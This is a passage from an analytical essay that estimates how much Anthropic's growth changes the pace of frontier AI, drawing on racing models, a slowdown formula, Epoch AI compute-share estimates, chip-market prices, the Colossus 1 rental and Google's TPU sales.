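| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 |

In the model, the effect of losing a lab depends on how many are left. Going from three labs to two delays the finish by almost ten months, and going from four to three delays it by about three and a half. Going from five to four causes no delay, because the labs are already doing as much research as the model allows. Most of the pressure to hurry comes from something like business stealing, in which a lab that finishes earlier takes part of its rivals' chance at the prize without making the prize larger.

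I wouldn't—

and Gan doesn't—treat these months as a forecast. He chose the three-lab figures to match a scenario in which racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Each of his labs also has its own computing power, which vanishes if the lab does, so r is effectively zero. And he assumes that adding labs doesn't by itself add danger. If each new lab brings its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows.

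Gan also looks at one lab holding back while two others carry on. When it cuts its research almost to nothing, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%. His formula for arrival dates implies that this delays them by only about two months, from 18 months to 20. With a smaller prize, rivals can instead respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

Labs in these models slow down only because they fear a catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, up to some maximum, and the risk of disaster grows as the leader gets further ahead of what is safe. When the risk is low, both go at full speed. Removing one then wouldn't slow the frontier, so long as the other kept going. When the risk is high enough, the leader sometimes pauses, but a firm that is behind still races to catch up.

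That last behavior may not require much calculation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose an unsafe option that let them move faster. If labs behave similarly, a strong Claude release could make rivals hurry. But the participants were playing a game and, unlike labs, couldn't run out of computer chips.

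### A formula for the slowdown

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Recall that losing Anthropic would cut the labs' total input by s × (1 − r), where s is now its share of research input alone. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to total input raised to a power b. If b is 1, doubling the input doubles the speed. If b is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the input. Then the slowdown without Anthropic is:

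1 − (1 − s(1 − r))^b

With illustrative values of s = 0.2, b = 0.5 and r = 0, the slowdown is 1 − √0.8, or about 11%, so progress that now takes three years would take about four months longer. If r is instead 0.7, also an illustrative value, the slowdown is 1 − √0.94, or about 3%, and the same progress would take about five weeks longer.

The formula leaves out how hard rivals work. They supply the other 80% of the input in this example, so a small change in their behavior matters a lot. Here is the same calculation if, without Anthropic, they would also do 5% less research of their own, as Lee and Wilde's model suggests, or 5% more, as Loury's does:

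| Replacement share (r) | Rivals' own research unchanged | 5% less | 5% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% slower | 13% slower | 8% slower |
| 0.7 | 3% slower | 5% slower | 1% slower |
| 1 | no change | 2% slower | 2% faster |

Even someone who knew r exactly would not know whether Anthropic speeds up AI.

The model also leaves out duplicated work. Labs keep many results private, so Anthropic must repeat some experiments that OpenAI has already done. If half its research is repetition, losing it would slow progress less than s implies. Its chips might even speed up progress more at a rival, which wouldn't need to repeat its own experiments. On the other hand, Gilbert points out that separate firms try different approaches, which a single firm finds hard to imitate. Intel tried to pursue two processor designs at once and gave one up because doing both was too difficult. Subtracting duplication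 from s could also count some of it twice, because a value of b below 1 may already reflect part of it.

### Pooled and leader-only frontiers

The formula assumes a pooled frontier, where every lab's work adds to a common stock of progress. This would be right if discoveries spread quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the frontier is instead whatever the best lab has, and other labs' research adds nothing to it. A lab then speeds up the frontier only by the amount of time it is ahead of the next-best lab.

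These pictures can lead to very different conclusions about the same company. Suppose Anthropic has 20% of the input and is two months behind the leader. On the pooled picture, with r at 0.7, removing Anthropic slows progress by 3%. On the leader-only picture, removing it has no direct effect and may speed progress up. If the leader has 30% of all research input and would get half of the chips that rivals took over, its input would rise to 37% of the old total. With b at 0.5, the leader would progress about 11% faster. In that case, Anthropic's growth has been slowing AI down by keeping chips from the company best able to use them.

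If Anthropic instead has a steady three-month lead, it advances the frontier by at most three months in the leader-only picture. In the pooled picture, a 3% slowdown delays the frontier by only eleven days in the first year, but the delay keeps growing.

Pooling also changes labs' incentives. In an idealized version of open source that Gan considers, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps a lab win the prize, and the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together, taking 69 months instead of 18. Because sharing removes much of the pressure to race, it would be a mistake to assume both the full pressure and the full benefits of shared research.

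Real labs are somewhere between the two pictures. They keep their training methods secret, but researchers change jobs, and anyone can study what a released model can do. Because of this partial sharing, lead time can understate what a leader contributes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because a follower that learns from the leader has less left to learn as the gap closes. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month by learning what the leader knows, and also takes about twelve months to overtake a leader that pauses.

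Those figures are for countries, and the gap between American labs is probably easier to close. OpenAI and Google have plenty of chips and do much of their own research, so they depend less on Anthropic than a distant follower would. If Anthropic is three months ahead of them, its absence might delay frontier AI by somewhat more than three months, but probably not by a year.

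## Estimates of Anthropic's share of computing power

The slowdown formula includes s, Anthropic's share of what frontier labs put into research. Anthropic doesn't publish a count of its chips, so outsiders have to estimate it. The most detailed public estimate is the AI Chip Users explorer, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026. It covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). On its central estimates, Anthropic had about 19% of the five labs' computing capacity at the end of 2025, and about 7% of all the AI computing capacity then running in the world.

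Epoch AI (2026) counts the chips a lab can use, which may differ greatly from those it owns. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their chips, while DeepMind can use only part of Google's. The count covers chips used for research, training and serving customers, including those that sit idle some of the time.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the estimate for December 31, 2025. The calculation goes like this:

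1. Anthropic's computing equipment could draw about 1,377 megawatts.
2. About 52% of that power went to Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designs. The rest went to Nvidia's chips and to Google's, which are called TPUs.
3. A megawatt of Trainium2 chips has the same peak 8-bit speed as about 754 H100s. A megawatt of the other chips matches about 977. Anthropic's mix averages about 865.
4. Multiplying 1,377 by 865 gives 1.19 million H100e.

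Epoch treats most of these inputs as ranges. Its model draws a random value from each range, multiplies the inputs, and repeats this many times. Ninety percent of the results fall between 842,000 and 1.72 million H100e.

Most of that spread comes from the power figure, which could be anywhere from 992 to 1,889 megawatts. Multiplying those two numbers by 865 gives 858,000 and 1.63 million, which covers almost the whole interval. The chip mix matters much less. When Epoch raised Trainium2's share from 20% to 80%, the central estimate fell only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

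The estimate depends heavily on the 1.4-gigawatt figure from OpenAI's memo. OpenAI, which put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, wrote the memo for its investors and had an obvious reason to understate a rival's capacity. The figure may also cover the power drawn by whole buildings, including cooling, rather than by the computing equipment alone. Epoch uses a wide range for the power figure to allow for both problems.

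Amazon's data centers offer a partial check. Project Rainier is a group of sites that Amazon is building for Anthropic with Trainium chips. Epoch estimates that the main campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably its main user too. Together, the two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium alone. Anthropic also rented a lot of Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above one million H100e is plausible.

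Amazon has also disclosed that it had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If Trainium2 accounted for half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic was using about 58% of those chips, which is plausible because it is by far Amazon's largest outside Trainium customer. These checks make it unlikely that Anthropic had only half a million H100e, but they aren't precise enough to separate 1.0 million from 1.4 million.

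### Power and spending disagree

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Yet its computing capacity at the end of that year, measured by power, was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, paid less for it, or used less efficient chips. The two figures may also rest on different accounting. Epoch doesn't choose among these explanations.

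Late growth probably explains little of the difference, though it could matter because a year's spending reflects the average fleet over twelve months, whereas the memo describes the fleet on the last day. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's computing bill for the first quarter of 2026 was around $3 billion, roughly what it would have been if spending had kept growing steadily at its 2024 to 2025 rate. A big surge in December should have produced a bigger bill. If both companies' spending grew steadily, Anthropic was spending at about 45% of OpenAI's rate by the end of 2025.

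That leaves price as the main possible explanation. To run three quarters as much power as OpenAI at 45% of the cost, Anthropic would have to pay about 40% less per gigawatt. Some discount is likely, though 40% would be a large one. Trainium2 chips are relatively cheap, partly because they are less efficient than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so a gigawatt of them does less computing.

The memo's estimate may have been too high. OpenAI could have counted capacity that Anthropic had reserved but wasn't yet paying for, though it would be odd for OpenAI to deliberately exaggerate a rival's size to its own investors.

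Epoch also estimated OpenAI's fleet from its spending, and got 1.64 million H100e. If Anthropic had paid the same prices as OpenAI, its fleet would have been only about 700,000 H100e, well below Epoch's interval. The Indiana campus would then make up two thirds of the fleet, leaving 230,000 H100e for Mississippi and all of Anthropic's TPUs and Nvidia chips. That seems too little, so the true figure is probably closer to the power estimate than to the spending estimate. But 1.19 million could easily be a few hundred thousand too high.

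### Anthropic's share

The table below gives Epoch's central estimates for the five labs in thousands of H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets. The growth column and the totals are calculated from those estimates.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 5.7× |
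| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 635 (587–787) | 3.1× |
| All five | 1,464 | 6,147 | 4.2× |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000. The difference is too small to affect anyone else's share much.

The estimates for OpenAI and SpaceX are better supported than those for DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, and an estimate from its spending gives nearly the same number of chips. SpaceX is a public company that has described its data centers in some detail. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch has to guess how the parent company divides its chips. It thinks DeepMind used about 46% of Google's running fleet, but the true share could be a third or two thirds. Meta needs many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram,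 and Epoch calls its estimate of the frontier lab's share "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy.'"

Anthropic has about 1.19 million of the five labs' 6.147 million H100e, or 19%. If the errors in these estimates are independent, its share could range from roughly 14% to 26%. If Anthropic had only the 700,000 H100e that its spending might suggest, its share would be about 12%.

Epoch has so far covered only five labs, the largest American developers. This leaves out Chinese labs and the models that Microsoft and Amazon build for themselves. Including them would lower Anthropic's share, though probably not by much.

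If b is 0.5, as before, and rivals would have used none of Anthropic's resources, progress without Anthropic would be 7% slower if its share is 14%, and 14% slower if its share is 26%. If rivals would have used 70% of those resources, the figures fall to 2% and 4%. The wide range for Anthropic's share is still useful, because it makes the answer uncertain by only a factor of two, far less than the uncertainty from not knowing the replacement share, r.

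These figures are for a world without Anthropic, whereas the main question is what would have happened if it had stayed small. This makes little difference, because the $433 million that Anthropic spent in 2023 would rent about 33,000 H100e for a year, less than 3% of the fleet it had at the end of 2025. That assumes a price of $1.50 per H100e-hour, which is near the top of what Epoch thinks large customers paid on long contracts in 2025.

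### Share of the world's chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, but some were still in boxes or waiting for power. Epoch AI assumes chips start running about three months after they are sold, which leaves around 16 million running. Anthropic's 1.19 million would be 7.4% of those. If installation took six months, only about 12 million were running and Anthropic had 10%. Anthropic's own figure is also uncertain, so its share could be from 5% to 14%.

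The five labs together had about 38% of the 16 million. The rest did many kinds of work, including running open-weight models (which anyone can download), recommending videos, generating images and helping with biology research.

The slowdown depends on Anthropic's share of computing power among frontier labs, because chips used to recommend videos don't advance the frontier. Its share of the world's computing power helps show how many chips a lab could in principle have bought in place of other buyers. At the end of 2025 there were about 10 million H100e outside the five labs, more than eight times what Anthropic had. A rival that wanted more chips didn't necessarily need Anthropic's, although long contracts tied up many of the others.

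### Who grew faster

By these estimates, Anthropic's computing capacity grew about 5.7-fold in 2025 and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold. Anthropic's share of the five labs' capacity rose from 14% to 19%. Since the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled that year, Anthropic's share of the world total must have nearly doubled from about 4%.

The gap in growth between Anthropic and OpenAI is less certain than it looks, because Epoch used different methods for Anthropic's two dates. Epoch had no power figure for 2024, so it based that estimate on spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A growth curve through those totals implies that Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch divided that rate by an estimated price of $1.95 per H100e-hour to get 209,000 H100e.

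A growth rate that compares a spending-based estimate for 2024 with a power-based estimate for 2025 partly reflects the disagreement between the two methods. If spending is used for both years, the two companies grew at almost the same rate. OpenAI's fleet grew from 506,000 to 1.64 million H100e, a factor of 3.2, and Anthropic's would have grown by a factor of about 3.4, assuming it paid OpenAI's prices in 2025. Even if the power estimate is right, the intervals around Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 estimates are consistent with growth by a factor of anywhere from 3.4 to 9.5.

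More recent spending suggests that Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI. Its computing costs have risen about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, compared with nearly $10 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter. So Anthropic was probably still spending less than OpenAI in the autumn, but the gap had narrowed a good deal.

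### Running, planned and promised capacity in 2026

Epoch AI's chip estimates stop at the end of 2025, and nobody has published an equally careful count since. Anthropic later gained about 280,000 H100e by renting Colossus 1, and Epoch estimates that the Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 in the first half of 2026. Adding both to the end-2025 figure gives about 1.67 million H100e by the middle of 2026. This total leaves out Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 and anything new from Google, Microsoft or Amazon's other sites.

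Colossus 1 also shows how one lab's share can rise while the frontier labs' total computing power stays the same, because SpaceXAI had been using the site itself before the capacity went to Anthropic. If that capacity had moved at the end of 2025, Anthropic's share of the five labs' total would have risen from 19% to 24%, and SpaceXAI's would have fallen from 10% to 6%.

Spending is a poor guide to how much capacity Anthropic has gained this year, because prices have changed so much. About half of its third-quarter bill was for the expensive short-term computing that Rijo describes. Google's deal with SpaceX shows how expensive chips had become. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips (about 280,000 H100e), or roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. Epoch thinks Anthropic was paying about $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024. Anthropic's quarterly bill more than tripled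 between the first and third quarters of 2026, but its fleet almost certainly grew by less.

In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026. Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, shows Anthropic at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. If these forecasts are right, Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI or soon will.

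At the 2025 average of 865 H100e per megawatt, five gigawatts would power 4.3 million H100e, or more with newer chips. World computing capacity has recently grown about 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). If it grew that much during 2026, Anthropic would end the year with at least 10% of it. But this estimate depends on Anthropic more than tripling its power capacity in twelve months, and data centers often open late.

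The largest figures cited for Anthropic's computing power are for capacity it has signed for, most of which isn't running. By October 2026 it had contracted for 15 gigawatts, but only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that had a specific site, according to *How AI is powered* (2026), Better Data Center Project's study of the company's power use. Even the capacity with a site may not all be running until 2028.

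Anthropic's accounts show a similar gap. By June 30 the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, but it had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

Signed contracts give some indication of future shares. In September, Parekh compared $517 billion of computing commitments at Anthropic with $750 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic's commitments were 69% of OpenAI's, almost the same as the ratio of their chips at the end of 2025. But Anthropic has signed much more since then, and the contracts run for different lengths of time. The commitments also include future capacity, which a lab can't use to train models today.

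Some observers expect Anthropic and OpenAI to end up with far more computing power than anyone else. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed this in an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026). The argument is that the two companies earn more from each chip than other users do, so they can outbid them. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if the two had 20% of the world's capacity and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Some of that growth could come from taking chips from other users, but only until those users had none left.

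### Chips for research and chips for customers

Anthropic's share of AI progress may differ from its one-fifth share of the chips, partly because many of its chips serve customers. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of reported spending, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion of its 2025 computing budget on research and training and $2.7 billion on running finished models. Research and training thus made up 60% of the total, compared with about half at OpenAI.

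If Anthropic split its chips between research and other uses in the same proportion as its spending, about 710,000 H100e were doing research at the end of 2025. That would be about 80% of OpenAI's roughly 870,000, a smaller gap than in their total fleets. But Anthropic spent only half as much on research computing as OpenAI, which spent about $8 billion. The estimates based on power and on spending therefore conflict here too.

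The research split at the other three labs is mostly unknown. Anthropic had 22% of the five labs' research compute if all four rivals used half their chips for research, and 17% if they used 70%. So a fifth is still a reasonable guess for s at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's share of chips may now be a worse guide to its share of research. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. Unless Claude has become much cheaper to run, or customers are paying much more for the same work, a larger fraction of Anthropic's chips must be serving customers. Its share of chips could then be growing while its share of research stays flat or falls. Anthropic must know how it currently divides its chips between research and serving customers, but settling the matter would also require the same information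 about its rivals.

### Claude on other companies' clouds

Customers can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run it on chips in their own data centers. Epoch includes these chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them and counts all the revenue as its own. It leaves most of the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for them.

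Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's sales through cloud companies from the money Anthropic passes on to them, which was about $360 million in 2025. Anthropic reportedly gives them around half of its gross margin on these sales, or perhaps 20% to 40% of the price. That implies sales of roughly $1 billion, a little under a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Since most of Anthropic's computing went to research, these sales probably used only about 10% of its total capacity.

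Different accounting therefore makes Anthropic's fleet look larger relative to OpenAI's than it would if both were counted the same way. Including Microsoft's chips for OpenAI models could add as much as 25% to OpenAI's total. With the full 25% added, Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 would have been 55% of OpenAI's rather than 68%. This matters less for the pace of research than for market share, because neither lab can easily use chips in another company's cloud business for its own experiments.

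### Different chips, used differently

H100e measures only peak 8-bit speed. A chip's performance in practice also depends on how fast it can reach its memory, how well it communicates with thousands of other chips, and how good the software is. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. Newer chips had improved much more at running agents than in peak 8-bit speed.

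About half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was Trainium2, which does about as much computing per watt as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips, including a growing number of Blackwells. If newer chips improve performance on research as much as on agents, Anthropic's share in H100e overstates what it could do. Nobody has published a comparison that would show whether they do.

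Using so many kinds of chips also takes work, because software written for one doesn't automatically run well on another. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors it had spent years building a system that assigns jobs to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. That makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. It took work to build, so a rival might not be able to get the same use out of Anthropic's fleet right away. A lab that had always used Nvidia chips could put Colossus 1 to work quickly, but would need time to adapt its training software to Trainium.

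Labs also differ in what they achieve with the chips they have. Epoch estimates that Meta's lab had almost as much capacity as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that SpaceXAI had about half as much. Few people would say that Meta was almost as important to the frontier that year. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 of them to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released.

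If Anthropic gets more progress from each chip than the rivals that would otherwise have it, its effect on the pace of frontier AI is larger than its share of chips implies. Moving a chip from Anthropic to Meta would then slow progress slightly, even though the chip would still be in use. If OpenAI or Google would have used the chip just as well, moving it to them would not slow progress.

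## Market data on chips, customers and capital

If Anthropic had stayed small, the chips it uses might have gone to a rival frontier lab, gone to some other company, or never been made. Anthropic takes share from its rivals only in the first case, so only those chips count toward the replacement share, r. When Anthropic outbids a bank or a company that generates videos, frontier labs as a group end up with more computing power, even though no extra chips are made.

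Prices, contracts and revenue give some idea of which of these happened, and the answer may differ for chips, customers and capital.

### Who went without chips

Data centers take a long time to build, so over a few months the supply of running chips is nearly fixed and extra demand mostly raises prices. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that hourly rents for GPUs had risen about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 GPU rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the market had expected it to fall as newer chips arrived. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

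Anthropic caused only part of the price increase. SemiAnalysis names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as the most visible source of demand, but also mentions Chinese open-weight models, image and video generators, and well-funded new labs. Memory chips had also become so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Nobody has worked out how much each factor contributed to the increase.

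Which buyers went without chips matters more for r. Frontier labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, while smaller AI companies and other businesses mostly rent for shorter periods. In early 2026 the big labs were also renting on shorter contracts, and they renewed their old H100 clusters instead of letting them return to the market. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 older chips, half the providers it asked had sold out. Its account suggests that small buyers lost out most, though SemiAnalysis benefits from interest in the shortage because it helps labs find chips and sells price data.

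This fits Epoch's point that the top labs weren't using most of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic could grow a lot without taking chips from OpenAI or Google. But those companies also wanted more chips, and might have bought some of Anthropic's if it had stayed small.

The split of the other new chips gives a rough estimate of how many of Anthropic's chips would otherwise have gone to its rivals. Epoch estimates that the world added about 10.7 million H100e in 2025, of which Anthropic took one million and its four main rivals took about 3.7 million. So the rivals got about 38% of the new capacity that didn't go to Anthropic. If they had taken the same fraction of Anthropic's chips, r would be 0.38. It is probably higher, because the big labs can outbid most other users. It should also rise over time, because when few other users are left to outbid, almost any existing chip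 Anthropic gets is one that a rival lab wanted.

The effect of Anthropic's growth depends heavily on a few sellers of computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and SpaceX chose to supply Anthropic even though each has its own frontier lab.

### The Colossus 1 rental

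Colossus 1 is the clearest example of chips moving from one frontier lab to another. SpaceX built the site, which has computing power equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s, to train Grok, its competitor to Claude. Renting it to Anthropic left the frontier labs' total computing power unchanged.

A transfer like this can still speed up AI if the new user gets more out of the chips. SpaceX had wanted to train Grok on three sites at once, but Colossus 1 was more than ten miles from the other two and the connections were too slow, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. The site also mixes several generations of Nvidia chips, so the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones when a training run uses them all.

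Tom's Hardware reports that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' theoretical computing power, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. At 11%, 300,000 H100e do as much work as 82,500 would at 40%. Moving them to a lab that reached 40% would add the equivalent of nearly 220,000 H100e to the frontier without any new chips. The real gain was probably smaller, because running models for customers also often leaves much of a chip's peak speed unused.

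Anthropic used Colossus 1 for customers, at least at first. When it announced the deal, it said the new capacity would directly help its paying subscribers, and it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on paid plans the same day. Serving more users doesn't make the next model better, but if Colossus 1 took over work that other chips had been doing, it would have freed those chips for research.

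Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In 2025, about 40% of its computing budget went to running finished models. So although revenue grew much faster than spending on computing, serving customers doesn't seem to have crowded out research.

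Anthropic's rent could also pay for more chips. SpaceX kept its newer site, Colossus 2, and planned to expand it to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100 chips. If SpaceX could not have afforded part of that expansion without Anthropic's rent, the deal added to the world's supply of AI chips. But another tenant might have paid similar rent.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a letter in which SpaceX's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. The lawyers were arguing that SpaceX didn't depend on Anthropic and so didn't have to file the contracts, which gave them a reason to make replacing Anthropic sound easy.

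Other deals suggest they were mostly right. Google rents 110,000 chips from SpaceX, and Reflection AI, a much smaller AI company, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). OpenAI is less likely to rent from SpaceX, because Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has sued it. If Anthropic hadn't taken Colossus 1, some of its capacity might have gone to Google, some to companies behind the frontier, and some might have stayed with a lab that used it badly.

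The contracts have also become harder to leave. When SpaceX described them in June, either side could give 90 days' notice to end them after the first three months. The versions Anthropic described in October cost about $3.1 billion a month in total once SpaceX delivers everything. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one contract or March 2027 on the other, so SpaceX can't take back any of the capacity before April 2027. Musk had said that SpaceX might need it back if computing power got very tight, but he seems not to expect that soon.

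### Google's chips and its own researchers

Google sells Anthropic far more computing capacity than SpaceX does. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. Anthropic already rents hundreds of thousands more through Google's cloud. SemiAnalysis points out that Meta and SpaceX can sell spare capacity and still reclaim it for their own researchers. Google can't do this under its long contracts with Anthropic.

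There is good evidence that Google's researchers wanted more chips. In May, Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported that they had to wait for access. Later in the year, CNBC reported that some couldn't get enough chips for ambitious projects. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* linked the shortage to the departure of some of the people who built Google's AI.

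Google was short of chips for customers too. Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, reports that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it didn't have the capacity. Since Google was rationing its models and renting chips from SpaceX, it would surely have found a use for Anthropic's TPUs.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a different account in October. He said DeepMind's frontier research gets first claim on computing power, even when this limits cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

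Both accounts could be true if the shortage mostly affects research outside the main Gemini effort. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said in a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) that researchers at top labs who don't work on the big training runs may get no chips at all. He left before Google's large sales to Anthropic, so those sales can't be the only reason for the shortage.

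If Pichai is right about Google's priorities, selling TPUs to Anthropic probably reduced Google's exploratory research and cloud revenue somewhat, but didn't slow Gemini much. In that case, Anthropic would have gained more frontier research than Google lost, at least for now. The loss could matter more later, since exploratory research at Google produced the transformer.

### Whether Anthropic's orders create more chips

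Google might not have ordered so many TPUs without Anthropic. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis saw a very large increase in TPU orders for 2026, which it traced to Google's decision to sell to outside customers. Anthropic was one of those customers and wanted at least a million TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

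Amazon also expanded for Anthropic. Its Project Rainier cluster was designed to have a million Trainium chips, and the two companies worked on it throughout 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Without Anthropic, Amazon would have had much less reason to make so many chips that few other large customers used. It might instead have filled the same buildings with Nvidia chips and rented them to OpenAI, which signed a cloud deal with Amazon in February 2026.

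An extra TPU or Trainium chip also doesn't necessarily add to the world's total supply of AI chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that these were the bottlenecks on production in 2025. If memory makers and packaging plants were already working at full capacity, a Trainium chip for Anthropic could have meant one fewer Nvidia chip for somebody else.

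According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anthropic went from a minor buyer to one of the largest during that time, yet growth didn't speed up. This might suggest that Anthropic only changed who got the chips, but total chip sales don't settle the matter.

But the effect could be too small to detect. Suppose chip sales grow from 100 to 250 in a year and Anthropic takes 25 of the 250, about the same fraction as it took of the capacity added in 2025. If chipmakers made half of those 25 only because Anthropic ordered them, sales without its orders would have reached 237.5, and growth would have been 2.4-fold rather than 2.5-fold. Epoch sees signs that growth may have slowed recently, but even those aren't statistically significant, so it could hardly detect a difference of this size.

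The sales figures fit two explanations. Sales growth might have slowed without new customers as large as Anthropic, in which case the steady growth would be partly Anthropic's doing. Or suppliers may have expanded as fast as they could, whatever Anthropic did.

Spending by the big cloud companies is similarly hard to interpret. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected from past growth that they would spend $155.1 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled that quarter, which evidently did little to change the cloud companies' spending right away.

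That isn't surprising, because Pichai says Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead. If Anthropic's growth in 2026 leads to more chips, most of them will arrive in 2028 or 2029. The past trend may also already reflect Anthropic's earlier orders.

Anthropic's contracts give suppliers a reason to expand, because guaranteed payments make building less risky. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. SemiAnalysis reports that smaller cloud companies use long contracts to borrow for new chips, and that rising rents encourage them to buy more. Anthropic therefore probably increases the supply of chips, but with a delay and by less than the number it orders.

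### Whose customers they were

Rivals' revenue didn't fall as Anthropic grew. These are the run rates given by You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, with OpenAI's first two figures worked out by subtraction:

| | Start of 2025 | Start of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1 billion | $9 billion | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $5.5 billion | $21 billion | $40 billion |
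| Both | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | $105 billion |

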